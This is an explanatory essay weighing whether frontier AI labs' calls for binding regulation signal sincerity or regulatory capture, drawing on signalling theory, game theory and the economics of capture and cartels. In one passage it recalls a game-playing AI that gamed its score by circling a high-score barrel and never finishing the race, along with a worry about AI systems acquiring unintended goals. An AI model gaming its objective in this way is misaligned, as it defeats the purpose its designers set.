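# When AI companies ask to be regulated: binding themselves or protecting their position

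## Two readings of a company that asks to be regulated

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Some of these labs have asked governments to regulate them. Anthropic, which describes itself as focused on safety, backed a California AI safety law in 2025. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked American lawmakers for mandatory tests of advanced models and a power to block their training or use. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leadership pressed for tighter rules the same day.

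Some people take a company's request for regulation as a sign that it believes its own warnings, since few businesses ask for limits on what they may sell. Others see an attempt at regulatory capture, which means steering regulation to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. People on both sides argued about this publicly in October 2025, and the same few have continued the argument since.

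### The exchange of October 2025

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* on 13 October 2025. The essay was the text of a talk to an AI conference in Berkeley. He called AI a "real and mysterious creature" and said he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems can end up with goals their makers never meant to give them. He recalled a 2016 experiment at OpenAI in which a program steering a boat in a racing game learned to circle through a high-score barrel, setting the boat on fire each time, and never finished the race. He also saw AI tools beginning to write parts of the code for their successors. His policy request was mild by comparison. He wanted the public to force companies like his to publish economic data, monitor their platforms for harm to mental health, and disclose what they know about systems that misbehave.

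David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Vice President JD Vance had already suggested in Paris that February that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*).

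Clark found the attack "perplexing". He compared a disclosure law to the label on food or medicine and said thresholds could protect startups from it, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) gave the company's full answer on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and, on his description, exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei said he would have preferred one federal standard, but that Congress was too slow. He also argued that hurting startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

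The exemption is a real answer to Sacks. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, fourteen times the cut-off. The point about customers is weaker, because the charge of regulatory capture is mainly about startups that want to train a model to replace Claude, not startups that build products on it.

Sacks's claim about the states was also weak. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that Anthropic was single-handedly behind the state laws, and noted that OpenAI and Meta had also spoken well of SB 53 after it passed. It added that Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, invests in AI startups. Dismissing arguments about regulation because of financial interest would therefore mean dismissing his too.

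### The "DMV for AI"

The next major dispute came in August 2026, over a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had made a month earlier for a US-led standards body for frontier AI. Lawfare likens the proposed body to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Amodei supported the idea. Sacks, who had given up his White House title but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, called it a "DMV for AI", after the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with queues. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a Freedom Bunker piece hostile to Anthropic, gives his reasoning that the body would report to the government and approve models before release, that models would queue for testing, and that China would win.

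The investor Gavin Baker went further on *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, saying that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker then put his worry more clearly, arguing, in TechFeed's summary, that if AI is dangerous, society can either concentrate it in a few companies and politicians or spread it as widely as possible, and that history gives little reason to trust concentrated power.

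Amodei replied on X on 15 August that this was a false choice. He argued that whether regulation concentrates power depends on what it contains, and that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier labs and favour smaller competitors. He gave the example of a testing scheme with harder tests for the most advanced models. He also argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation because of the scaling laws, the observation that models improve as their developers spend more on computation. Sacks answered with nine posts, one of which invoked George Stigler, the economist who held that industries acquire regulation and run it mainly for their own benefit.

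Kahn, who covers AI for *Fortune*, sided with Amodei on the main point. San Francisco regulates its restaurants, and although large chains probably find compliance easier, the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about frontier AI, where a handful of companies compete and losing one would matter far more than losing a restaurant.

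### The proposal and the counter-charge

Anthropic builds AI while saying that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history. The company admits this awkward position, which underlies the quarrel. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes its explanation that this is a "calculated bet", because if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for safety-focused labs to lead. When the journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark why private companies should build something comparable to a nuclear weapon at all, Clark compared AI to a factory that makes both scooters and nuclear weapons, and said the main question was how society should govern such factories.

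An outsider cannot check the bet by reading about it, since a company that cared only about money could publish the same paragraph. The proposal studied here is therefore that a lab that builds a dangerous technology for safety's sake should prove its sincerity by backing law that constrains it. Such law is self-binding regulation, which forces the company backing it to act differently than it otherwise would. Amodei has also offered a practical argument for law. In his November proposal, he welcomed voluntary commitments but said that a single company breaking its word could put the public at risk.

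Critics respond that these laws are entrenching regulation, which makes it harder for rivals to enter or catch up, whatever its stated purpose. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), one of the fuller versions of this argument, says that an audit is a fixed cost that a large company can absorb but a startup cannot, and that a federal approval process tied to model size would let Anthropic through and stop newcomers. It adds that the experts advising the agency would come from nonprofits that share donors with Anthropic, and that Meta would be the competitor with the most to lose because its models are open. It also criticizes Amodei's September essay for leaving out product liability, the one cost that grows with what a product does.

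That last complaint needs updating, because the November proposal would leave companies liable under existing law even when they comply with the new safety rules. Still, keeping an existing liability is a smaller concession than accepting a new one. The critics also disagree with each other about liability. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner counts new liability expenses among the barriers Anthropic is raising against small rivals, while Townhall treats liability as what Anthropic wants to avoid.

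Some people outside the right, and some who accept that AI is dangerous, also distrust the labs' proposals. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI could help people build biological weapons but objects to a few private companies deciding who may work on frontier AI.

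### The legal instruments

Licensing bars a company from training or releasing a model without government permission. Mandatory testing requires a company to have its model examined for dangerous abilities by a government agency or an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests labs' models or audits their safety practices. A testing rule doesn't necessarily let anyone block a release, but many proposals combine the two. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed giving the government standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent tests, with penalties tied to global revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Sacks's joke about the DMV amounts to a prediction that mandatory testing will become licensing in practice, because nobody can use a model while it waits for its test.

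Disclosure duties require a company to publish or report information, such as its safety protocols, but do not specify what those protocols must contain. Liability makes a company pay for harm its product causes, usually after a court finds the company at fault.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run and modify it. Once copies circulate, the developer has little control over their use. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. Lawmakers can also set a threshold by revenue, as in SB 53. A compute threshold would cover a small company that trains one very large model, but a revenue threshold might not.

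Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. Anthropic opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### Motive, bindingness and effect on rivals

Sacks and Amodei often talk past each other because they are answering different questions. One can ask what the company intends, whether the rule binds it, or whether the rule burdens its rivals more, and answering one of these does not settle the others.

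Intention is the hardest of these to observe. Fortune (2026) reports an interview in which Amodei said that warning about risks "is not in our commercial interest". *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling Anthropic's talk of danger "incredible marketing". Both men have products to sell, and neither remark settles what Anthropic intends.

It is easier to investigate whether a rule binds its backer, because one can compare the rule with what the company already does. In his November proposals, Amodei wants the law to require outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Anthropic already works with such evaluators, so that rule would change little at the company for now, though it would prevent the company from ending the arrangement later. He also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a more capable new model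 to improve future ones, which is at least four times the 14-day wait Anthropic plans to try on its own.

Regulation affects different rivals differently. An exemption for small companies protects startups but does nothing for Meta. Controls on chip exports, which Amodei also wants, burden Chinese developers and the companies that sell to them. Even among companies that aren't exempt, the burden is unequal. If an annual audit cost $10 million, that would be 2% of revenue for a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold, but about 0.015% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at a reported $65 billion a year by August 2026.

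The two questions that aren't about motive form a grid. The rules in it are invented, and their backer is a large lab that has the best model on the market and earns tens of billions of dollars a year.

| | Rivals bear no heavier burden | Rivals bear a heavier burden |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule binds the backer** | The company with the highest-scoring model must wait 90 days before using it to build a successor. All others may go ahead. | Every company must put each new model through a government test that takes four months and costs $50 million. |
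| **The rule does not bind the backer** | Companies with revenue above $1 billion must publish a safety policy. The backer already does so and means to continue. | No company may publish the weights of a large model. The backer sells access to its models and never planned to publish any. |

People keep overlooking the government test in the upper right when they argue about regulation in public. The rule binds the large lab, which wanted to release its model at once and now loses four months of sales, but the $50 million hardly affects its finances. A startup with $100 million in the bank spends half of it on the test and then pays its staff for four months with nothing to sell. The lab's admirers are therefore right that the rule binds it, and its critics are right that the rule protects its position.

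It is also hard to tell from such a rule why the lab supports it. A lab that fears its own models would accept the delay for the sake of the test, but so might a lab that fears competition, if it expected to gain more from the startup's failure than it lost in four months.

The same rule can belong in a different cell depending on who backs it. A ban on publishing weights would require no change from a lab with closed models, but would force a lab that publishes its models to change its business. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei has conceded that a ban would shield labs like his from competition, but insisted that this "has never been my goal". Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that he rejects a ban and asks instead for mandatory safety tests of open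 and closed models before release.

Evidence could come closer to settling the dispute over those tests than any other between the two sides. Sacks says that approval queues would slow the whole American industry "horribly". If he is right, they would slow Anthropic too, so the rule would bind the company that backs it. The two sides still disagree about the effect on rivals. Amodei answers that models behind the frontier would face lighter tests. Whether that is enough depends on how a statute defines the frontier, how long the tests take and who pays for them.

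## Backing regulation as evidence of sincerity

### Who has asked labs to back binding law

Several people have suggested that a lab should earn trust by supporting regulation, though they have asked for different things. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman started AI Lab Watch, a website that lists what frontier labs should do about safety and grades them on it (*Introducing AI Lab Watch*). His *Questions for labs* lists matters he thought the companies should clear up. A reader replied that the list needed more about government policy, and called engagement with governments "one of the most credible ways" for a lab to show that it is committed to safety. The reader would consider a lab with a better influence on government more responsible than one with slightly better internal rules.

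Stein-Perlman pointed out that a lab could honestly support a law's goals in public while privately lobbying to fix a defect in it, which would technically count as lobbying to weaken the law. He later added that he believed OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had privately tried to make the EU's AI Act worse, contradicting what OpenAI and Altman said in public. If he was right, anyone judging the companies only by their public statements would have missed this.

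In August 2024, former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) applied the idea to California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models publish a safety protocol and protected employees who told the state about dangers. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they told the governor that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that "actual regulation is on the table". They argued that the bill mostly required what OpenAI had already promised voluntarily, so OpenAI's opposition cast doubt on those promises. They contrasted this with Anthropic, which had listed its objections, asked for changes and then concluded that the bill would probably do more good than harm. OpenAI told Business Insider that it strongly disagreed with their description of its position. The governor vetoed the bill.

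By July 2025, support for regulation had become an item on a scorecard of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) compares how seven of them lobbied on the EU's AI Act, state laws and preemption.

A lab can easily pass such a test if the available laws require little. In *AI companies' policy advocacy* (2025), Stein-Perlman wrote that all the American frontier companies opposed strong regulation to varying degrees. He thought SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a similar New York bill, were too weak to make much difference, although he deferred to experts who were more hopeful. He also thought Anthropic basically opposed any regulation beyond transparency, but that is out of date. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for blocking unsafe models, Amodei asked for "more serious and binding regulation".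 He called the company's proposals "first steps to signal our seriousness", so he seems to accept that outsiders may judge Anthropic partly by the laws it backs.

Other people who worry about AI risk have not made backing regulation a condition of sincerity. Holden Karnofsky, who discloses that his wife works at Anthropic and owns equity in it, wrote in 2023 that AI companies generally shouldn't try to get governments to pay more attention to AI. In Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help*, he instead suggests checking whether the wish to commercialise successfully could justify a decision that a company says is for humanity's benefit. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) lists lobbying for helpful measures as one of several things a responsible lab could do. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* sets a harder test, which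 is whether a lab can notice that its safety efforts are failing and stop scaling up its models until it understands them better. Backing safety bills would not be enough to pass this test, and the piece concludes that every major lab fails it.

### The case for keeping labs out of it

Some sceptics think it is a mistake to look for sincerity at all. Training a frontier model, they argue, costs so much that only large investors and technology companies can fund it, and they want a return. A lab that gave up profit for safety would lose its funding to a competitor. So the labs that stay at the frontier will behave like ordinary profit-seeking companies, whatever their founders believe. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, and he returned as chief executive within days.

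On this view, a lab's policy team does the same job as lobbyists in any other industry. Nobody on the team has to be dishonest, because executives can veto a proposal that would cost too much and employees who own shares learn not to write one. Legislators who start from a lab's own safety policy start with something the company already finds tolerable. The sceptics add that democracies don't usually ask an industry whether it would like to be regulated, and would consult the labs about technical facts but have others draft the rules.

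Labs' need for funding is a good reason to keep them away from drafting laws, but a weaker reason to ignore which laws they support. The Future of Life Institute records that in 2025 Anthropic opposed preemption of state AI laws while Google, Meta and OpenAI supported it, which suggests that funding doesn't force every lab to behave alike. The difference could still be commercial, for instance if Anthropic's customers pay more for caution.

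Incentives also don't predict a lab's behaviour very well. A commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* noted that Google DeepMind's staff hold shares in a company with many other sources of income, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI. That should make regulation easiest for Google's lab to bear, but Google opposed SB 1047.

### When support is a costly signal

A costly signal is an act that reveals a company's motives because a company with other motives would lose too much by doing it. The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973, using education as an example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is. If able people find it easier to get a degree, some level of extra pay may make a degree worthwhile only for them. Employers can then use the degree to identify able applicants, even if it taught them nothing.

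To apply this to AI, call a lab sincere if it would give up profit to make AI safer, and insincere if it cares only about profit. Real companies contain people of both kinds, so this is a simplification. Let R be what a lab gains in reputation by backing a rule, for example because it can hire more easily or because regulators trust it more. Let c_S be what a sincere lab loses by being bound, and c_I what an insincere lab loses. Support separates the two only if

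c_S < R < c_I.

Suppose R is $300 million, c_S is $100 million and c_I is $500 million. Backing the rule would leave the sincere lab $200 million better off and the insincere lab $200 million worse off, so only the sincere lab backs it.

A testing law would burden an insincere lab more than a sincere one, even though an auditor would charge both the same fee. This is mainly because the insincere lab places more value on the freedom to stop testing. A sincere lab plans to keep testing its models anyway, so the law takes little away from it. An insincere lab may be running the same tests today, while they are cheap, but it wants to be able to skip them once they threaten to delay a lucrative product. Saunders and Kokotajlo relied on this reasoning when they inferred from OpenAI's opposition that its voluntary promises might be weak. But a lab that means to keep its promises might also oppose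 a law because it fears lawsuits over how a court will read those promises.

This is awkward for the idea of self-binding regulation, because in Spence's model the sincere lab is the one that finds the signal easy to send. A law that forces a company to change a lot is therefore not necessarily the best proof of its sincerity. Supporting a law that requires only what Anthropic already does could still be good evidence, provided that an insincere company in Anthropic's position would have been very reluctant to lose the option of stopping those practices.

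The signal also fails if R is too large. If public alarm about AI raised R to $600 million in the example above, both labs would back the rule and an observer would learn nothing. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A company that has just had such incidents has a reputation to repair whatever it believes about AI, so its request is weak evidence of sincerity. Karnofsky sees some good in this, because if labs act responsibly for the sake of publicity or recruitment, enough people must care about AI risk to make it worthwhile.

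Support for a bill is weaker evidence of sincerity if the bill has been softened, because both sincere and insincere labs find a softer bill easier to accept. The exception is when the changes removed only burdens that did nothing for safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, the changes to SB 1047 that followed Anthropic's objections softened key provisions. Anthropic then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Stein-Perlman thinks many people misread this letter as more supportive than it was, and classes the company as neutral on the final bill.

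### How far an endorsement should change one's mind

In practice some insincere labs will back a given bill and some sincere ones won't, so an observer has to work with probabilities. Imagine 200 labs, half of them sincere. Before seeing what a lab does, an observer should give it a 50% chance of being sincere. Now suppose that a sincere lab backs a certain bill with probability 0.9 and an insincere lab with probability 0.6. Then 90 sincere labs and 60 insincere ones back it, and the chance that a backer is sincere is

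90 / (90 + 60) = 60%.

If insincere labs back the bill with probability only 0.1, 10 of them will be among the backers, and the chance that a backer is sincere rises to 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%. The sincere labs behave the same way in both cases, so how strongly an endorsement suggests sincerity depends on how many insincere labs would also have made it.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, but the arithmetic also shows that a refusal can be more revealing than support. In the first case, 10 sincere labs and 40 insincere ones decline to back the bill, so a lab that declines has only a 20% chance of being sincere. Refusal therefore lowers the chance that a lab is sincere by 30 points, compared with the 10-point rise from support. People who use bills to test labs' sincerity have good reason to pay attention to opposition.

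That assumes nearly all sincere labs would like the bill, but Amodei gives a reason they might not. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could easily have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic found this with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that mattered very little could end up taking 95% of the compliance effort. Suppose that, for such reasons, only 50 of the 100 sincere labs back a bill, along with 40 of the insincere ones. A lab that declines still has a 45% chance of being sincere (50 out of 110), so its refusal is very weak evidence of insincerity. However, a company that simply dislikes being regulated will also say the bill is badly drafted.

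Repeated support raises the probability of sincerity slowly. Each endorsement of the weaker kind multiplies the odds of sincerity by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so it would take six to push the probability above 90%. Even that assumes the decisions are independent, which is unlikely when the same executives make all of them.

### Bills that are unlikely to pass

Endorsing a law costs a company very little if it doesn't expect the law to pass. If a bill would impose a burden of $1 billion and has a 5% chance of becoming law, the expected burden is 0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million. A lab that gains $100 million in reputation by endorsing the bill can expect to benefit overall, even if it would hate to be bound by it.

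Even $50 million overstates the expected cost of the endorsement, because the lab faces most of that risk whether or not it endorses the bill. The cost depends on how much the endorsement raises the bill's chances of passing. Raising them from 4% to 5% costs the lab $10 million, while raising them from 40% to 60% in an evenly split legislature costs $200 million. Praise costs almost nothing once a bill is nearly certain to become law. Observers should therefore give the most weight to support offered while the outcome is open and the lab's endorsement could decide it. Meta's praise for SB 53 is weak evidence by this standard, since it came after the legislature had voted.

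Asking for a law that nobody has written yet commits a company to even less. In its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI says it has consistently argued for federal guidelines as the best way to encourage innovation and give startups a level playing field. There may be good reasons to prefer one national rule, but nobody can calculate the burden that a general call for federal rules would impose. Saunders and Kokotajlo had already objected in 2024 that congressional leaders had said they were unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation, and that Congress could override California's law if it ever changed its mind.

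A lab's spending on a campaign for regulation is better evidence of sincerity than its words, because the money is gone even if the bill fails. Amodei says Anthropic intends to give its 2026 proposals "substantial financial backing". That makes the proposals harder to dismiss as talk, but it does not establish the motive, because a company would also spend heavily on a law that hurt its competitors.

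### Why a lab might race and still ask for rules

Critics often ask why a lab that fears AI doesn't slow down. The usual answer is that slowing down alone would achieve little and hurt the lab a lot. Suppose two labs, A and B, each have a new model and can either wait for thorough safety tests or release it at once. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases at once |
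|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A releases at once** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B waits, Lab A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If Lab B releases, Lab A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Lab A therefore does better by releasing whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. Both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. Neither lab can fix this by waiting alone, but a law could fix it by making both wait. A lab can therefore race and ask for regulation at the same time without being a hypocrite.

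But a would-be cartel has the same preference. The same numbers fit if "waits" becomes "keeps its prices high" and "releases at once" becomes "cuts its prices". Two companies that want high prices can't trust each other not to cut them, so they would welcome a law that kept prices high. The labs could benefit even without fixing prices. If they found it expensive to release a new model every few months, a compulsory wait would save both of them money, and they could describe it as a safety measure.

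The table leaves out everyone but the labs. The public gains along with them if waiting prevents a disaster, but loses while they gain if waiting only lets them charge more or spend less. An observer can't tell the two cases apart from the labs' preference for the rule, and needs evidence about what the rule does for safety.

### When every regulated company gains

A company can also want a binding rule for reasons that are neither noble nor harmful. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a game between a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts the model for a particular use, such as healthcare. The developer first decides how much to invest in the model's performance and safety, and the specialist can then add to both. They share the revenue, which grows with performance and safety. Each pays for its own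 improvements, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount added. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the specialist's finished product, or both.

Both companies in the game invest in safety only because customers pay for it. Each bears the full cost of its own safety work but receives only part of the resulting revenue, so both do less than would be best for them jointly.

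In the simplest version, the companies split revenue equally, and performance and safety are equally valuable and equally costly. The formulas then give these results.

| Rule | Safety of the finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Minimum of 0.45 for the specialist only | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Minimum of 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

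The second row shows the backfiring effect. Without any rule, the developer supplies 0.25 of the safety and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.45, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist does only the minimum, so safety falls from 0.50 to 0.45. A minimum well above 0.50 would have avoided this. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever costs take this form and the companies would have invested in both qualities without regulation.

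This is a reason to examine whom a lab wants the law to bind. The Future of Life Institute records that Google argued for placing the EU's obligations further down the value chain, and that OpenAI argued that models like GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses. In the game, the developer gains from that arrangement when the standard is weak. The companies may also have held the respectable view that risks depend mostly on how people use a model.

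In the third row, both companies do more safety work than either would have chosen alone, and both earn more. A simple agreement wouldn't achieve this, because the specialist moves last and would save money by breaking it. The law works as a commitment device, which holds people to a plan they would otherwise abandon. Laufer and colleagues point out that both companies would be willing to pay for such a rule.

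This shows that support for a binding rule does not prove sincerity. Both companies in the game are insincere by the definition used above, yet both want the rule, even though it forces them to act differently. In Spence's terms, c_I has fallen below zero, so an insincere company would back the rule even if doing so earned it no reputation. This is not regulatory capture, though, because the product is twice as safe and no one in the game loses.

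It is less clear how much of this carries over to frontier labs. The two companies in the game are partners who share revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. Laufer and colleagues leave competition for future work. Their game also has no newcomers, so it cannot show whether a costly standard could keep new companies out of the market, as critics such as Sacks fear.

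## How rules can protect the companies they bind

Economists have long studied how a company can gain from a rule that binds it. The rule may keep newcomers out of the market, or burden existing rivals more heavily than the company that backs it. It may also draw support from people who want it for moral reasons, which helps the company get what it wants commercially. Or it may help competitors restrict their output together, as a cartel does.

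### Keeping newcomers out

A profitable industry attracts new companies, which push prices down. Established companies can rarely prevent this by themselves, but a government can, by requiring permission to do business or setting conditions that few newcomers can meet. George Stigler, whom Sacks invoked against Amodei, argued in a 1971 article, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. He thought any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. It might also ask the state for subsidies, help in fixing prices, or action against substitutes, as butter producers did against margarine. Dickinson (2026) relies on Stigler's article in *Law Proofing the Future* to argue against special laws for AI.

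A legislature may agree to a rule that costs most voters money if the company that gains from it lobbies much harder than the voters who lose. Suppose a rule lets one company charge each of 100 million customers an extra $5 a year. The rule is worth $500 million a year to the company, which can hire many lobbyists for a small part of that. Hardly any customer will spend an afternoon fighting over $5.

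Dickinson adds that lawmakers depend heavily on technology companies for information. An agency may struggle to hire good engineers, and even those it hires won't know how companies adjust their algorithms in use or what trade-offs they make, so the agency asks the companies. The companies often recommend their own internal practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that a competitor with less money or a different technical design will find it harder to comply.

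A rule can keep newcomers out and still be good. Medical licensing raises surgeons' incomes, but few people would abolish it for that reason. If a startup can't afford to check whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, a law that keeps the model off the market protects both the established labs and the public. Critics who show that a rule excludes newcomers still need to show that the public would have been better off with those newcomers in the market.

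### Raising rivals' costs

Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from something that raises its own costs, as long as it raises its competitors' costs more. They contrasted this with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until a rival fails. Predatory pricing loses money at the start and may not work, while raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival survives.

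Imagine a lab that sells 10 million subscriptions at $20 a month. A new rule adds $1 to its monthly cost of serving each subscriber and $4 to its rivals' cost. The rivals raise their prices by $3, so the lab can do the same without losing customers to them. If its subscribers all stay, it earns $3 more from each and spends $1 more, which leaves it $20 million a month better off. In general the company gains if

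Δp > Δc,

where Δp is the price increase that the rule makes possible for the company and Δc is the increase in its own cost per subscription. Had the rivals raised their prices by only 50 cents, the lab would have lost money on the rule.

Many safety duties cost the same however much a company sells. A company has to write a safety protocol and pay an independent evaluator whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The table compares a fixed cost of $20 million a year with a charge proportional to revenue, set so that the largest company pays the same under both.

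| Annual revenue | Fixed cost of $20 million as a share of revenue | Amount due under a charge of 0.04% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% | $20 million |
| $500 million | 4% | $200,000 |
| $50 million | 40% | $20,000 |

The fixed cost weighs a thousand times more heavily on the smallest company than on the largest, while the proportional charge weighs equally on both. A fixed cost also protects the largest company in a different way from the $4 in the subscription example. Because the bill stays the same however much a small company sells, it gives the company no immediate reason to raise its prices. But it may drive the company out of business, or deter investors from funding it in the first place.

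The cost of a training run is sometimes a better yardstick than revenue. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), quote an economist at an American think tank who said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The $20 million would add only 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, so a company that can afford the run can probably afford the audit. But it would add 40% to the cost of a $50 million run. Fixed costs are therefore a bigger threat to companies that follow the frontier cheaply than to companies that try to overtake it, unless the law exempts the followers.

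### Moral and commercial backers

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in the federal government, gave the coalition its name in his 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists". Some American states and towns banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the legal shops were closed. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' reason in public while quietly taking money from the bootleggers.

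The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, says that AI safety advocates are the Baptists in this story. They have a receptive audience. In a Pew poll the institute cites, 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high, and only 25% said the same of the benefits. The labs would then be the bootleggers. An expert in the study by Wei and colleagues similarly said that some companies may genuinely support regulation, but that more self-interested ones can co-opt their positions, accidentally or on purpose.

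Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into the role of either the Baptists, who made the moral case for banning Sunday alcohol sales, or the bootleggers, who profited from the ban. It makes the moral argument and also sells the product. This makes its warnings harder to trust than a Baptist's, but it doesn't make them false, just as how harmful alcohol was didn't depend on who profited from the ban.

Yandle's theory is more useful for explaining which version of a rule gets passed. Someone who worries about dangerous models might be satisfied with either a tax on risky training or a cap on the number of companies allowed to do it. An established lab would much prefer the cap, provided it was one of those allowed. If the advocates don't mind which version they get, the lab has a good chance of getting the cap.

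### Pacing the frontier and the cartel charge

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to sell less or charge more. A law can stop its members from breaking the agreement, as in the earlier example of two companies that want high prices. In the United States, the members would also need the government's permission, because antitrust law, which protects competition, forbids most such agreements.

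In September 2026 Amodei called on the labs and the government to "pace the frontier", which means slowing the development of the most capable models through regulation and voluntary cooperation. He also wanted a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could hold certain conversations about safety. Altman and Elon Musk of xAI both supported pacing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposal would create a cartel of AI companies.

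The article suggests that the motive is the cost of competing. Labs spend enormous amounts on training because each is afraid of falling behind, and the article notes that OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue. For example, imagine two labs that each have revenue of $30 billion a year and spend $20 billion of it on training. If only one cuts its training budget to $10 billion, it saves $10 billion but falls behind and loses $15 billion in sales, so neither lab will make the cut alone. If both make the cut, neither falls behind and each is $10 billion better off, but their customers get worse models than they would have had otherwise.

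Such a deal would fail if a third company kept spending and overtook them both. The American Conservative is therefore suspicious of Amodei's wish to coordinate with China, whose cheap open-weight models compete with Claude and ChatGPT. It also compares his proposals with earlier arrangements, such as the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, under which American industries coordinated with the government's approval. Railway companies once lobbied to make publishing their rates compulsory, which stopped members of their cartel from secretly undercutting one another. The magazine argues that opening the labs' records to check their safety commitments would serve the same purpose.

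The railway comparison is only partly convincing. A cartel can check directly from published rates whether a member is cheating, whereas an inspector who checks whether a lab tests its models learns little about what the lab charges. Pacing also wouldn't stop labs from competing on price to sell the models they already have. But customers can lose from slow progress as well as from high prices, and an inspector who could see a lab's training plans would be useful to companies that had agreed to spend less on training.

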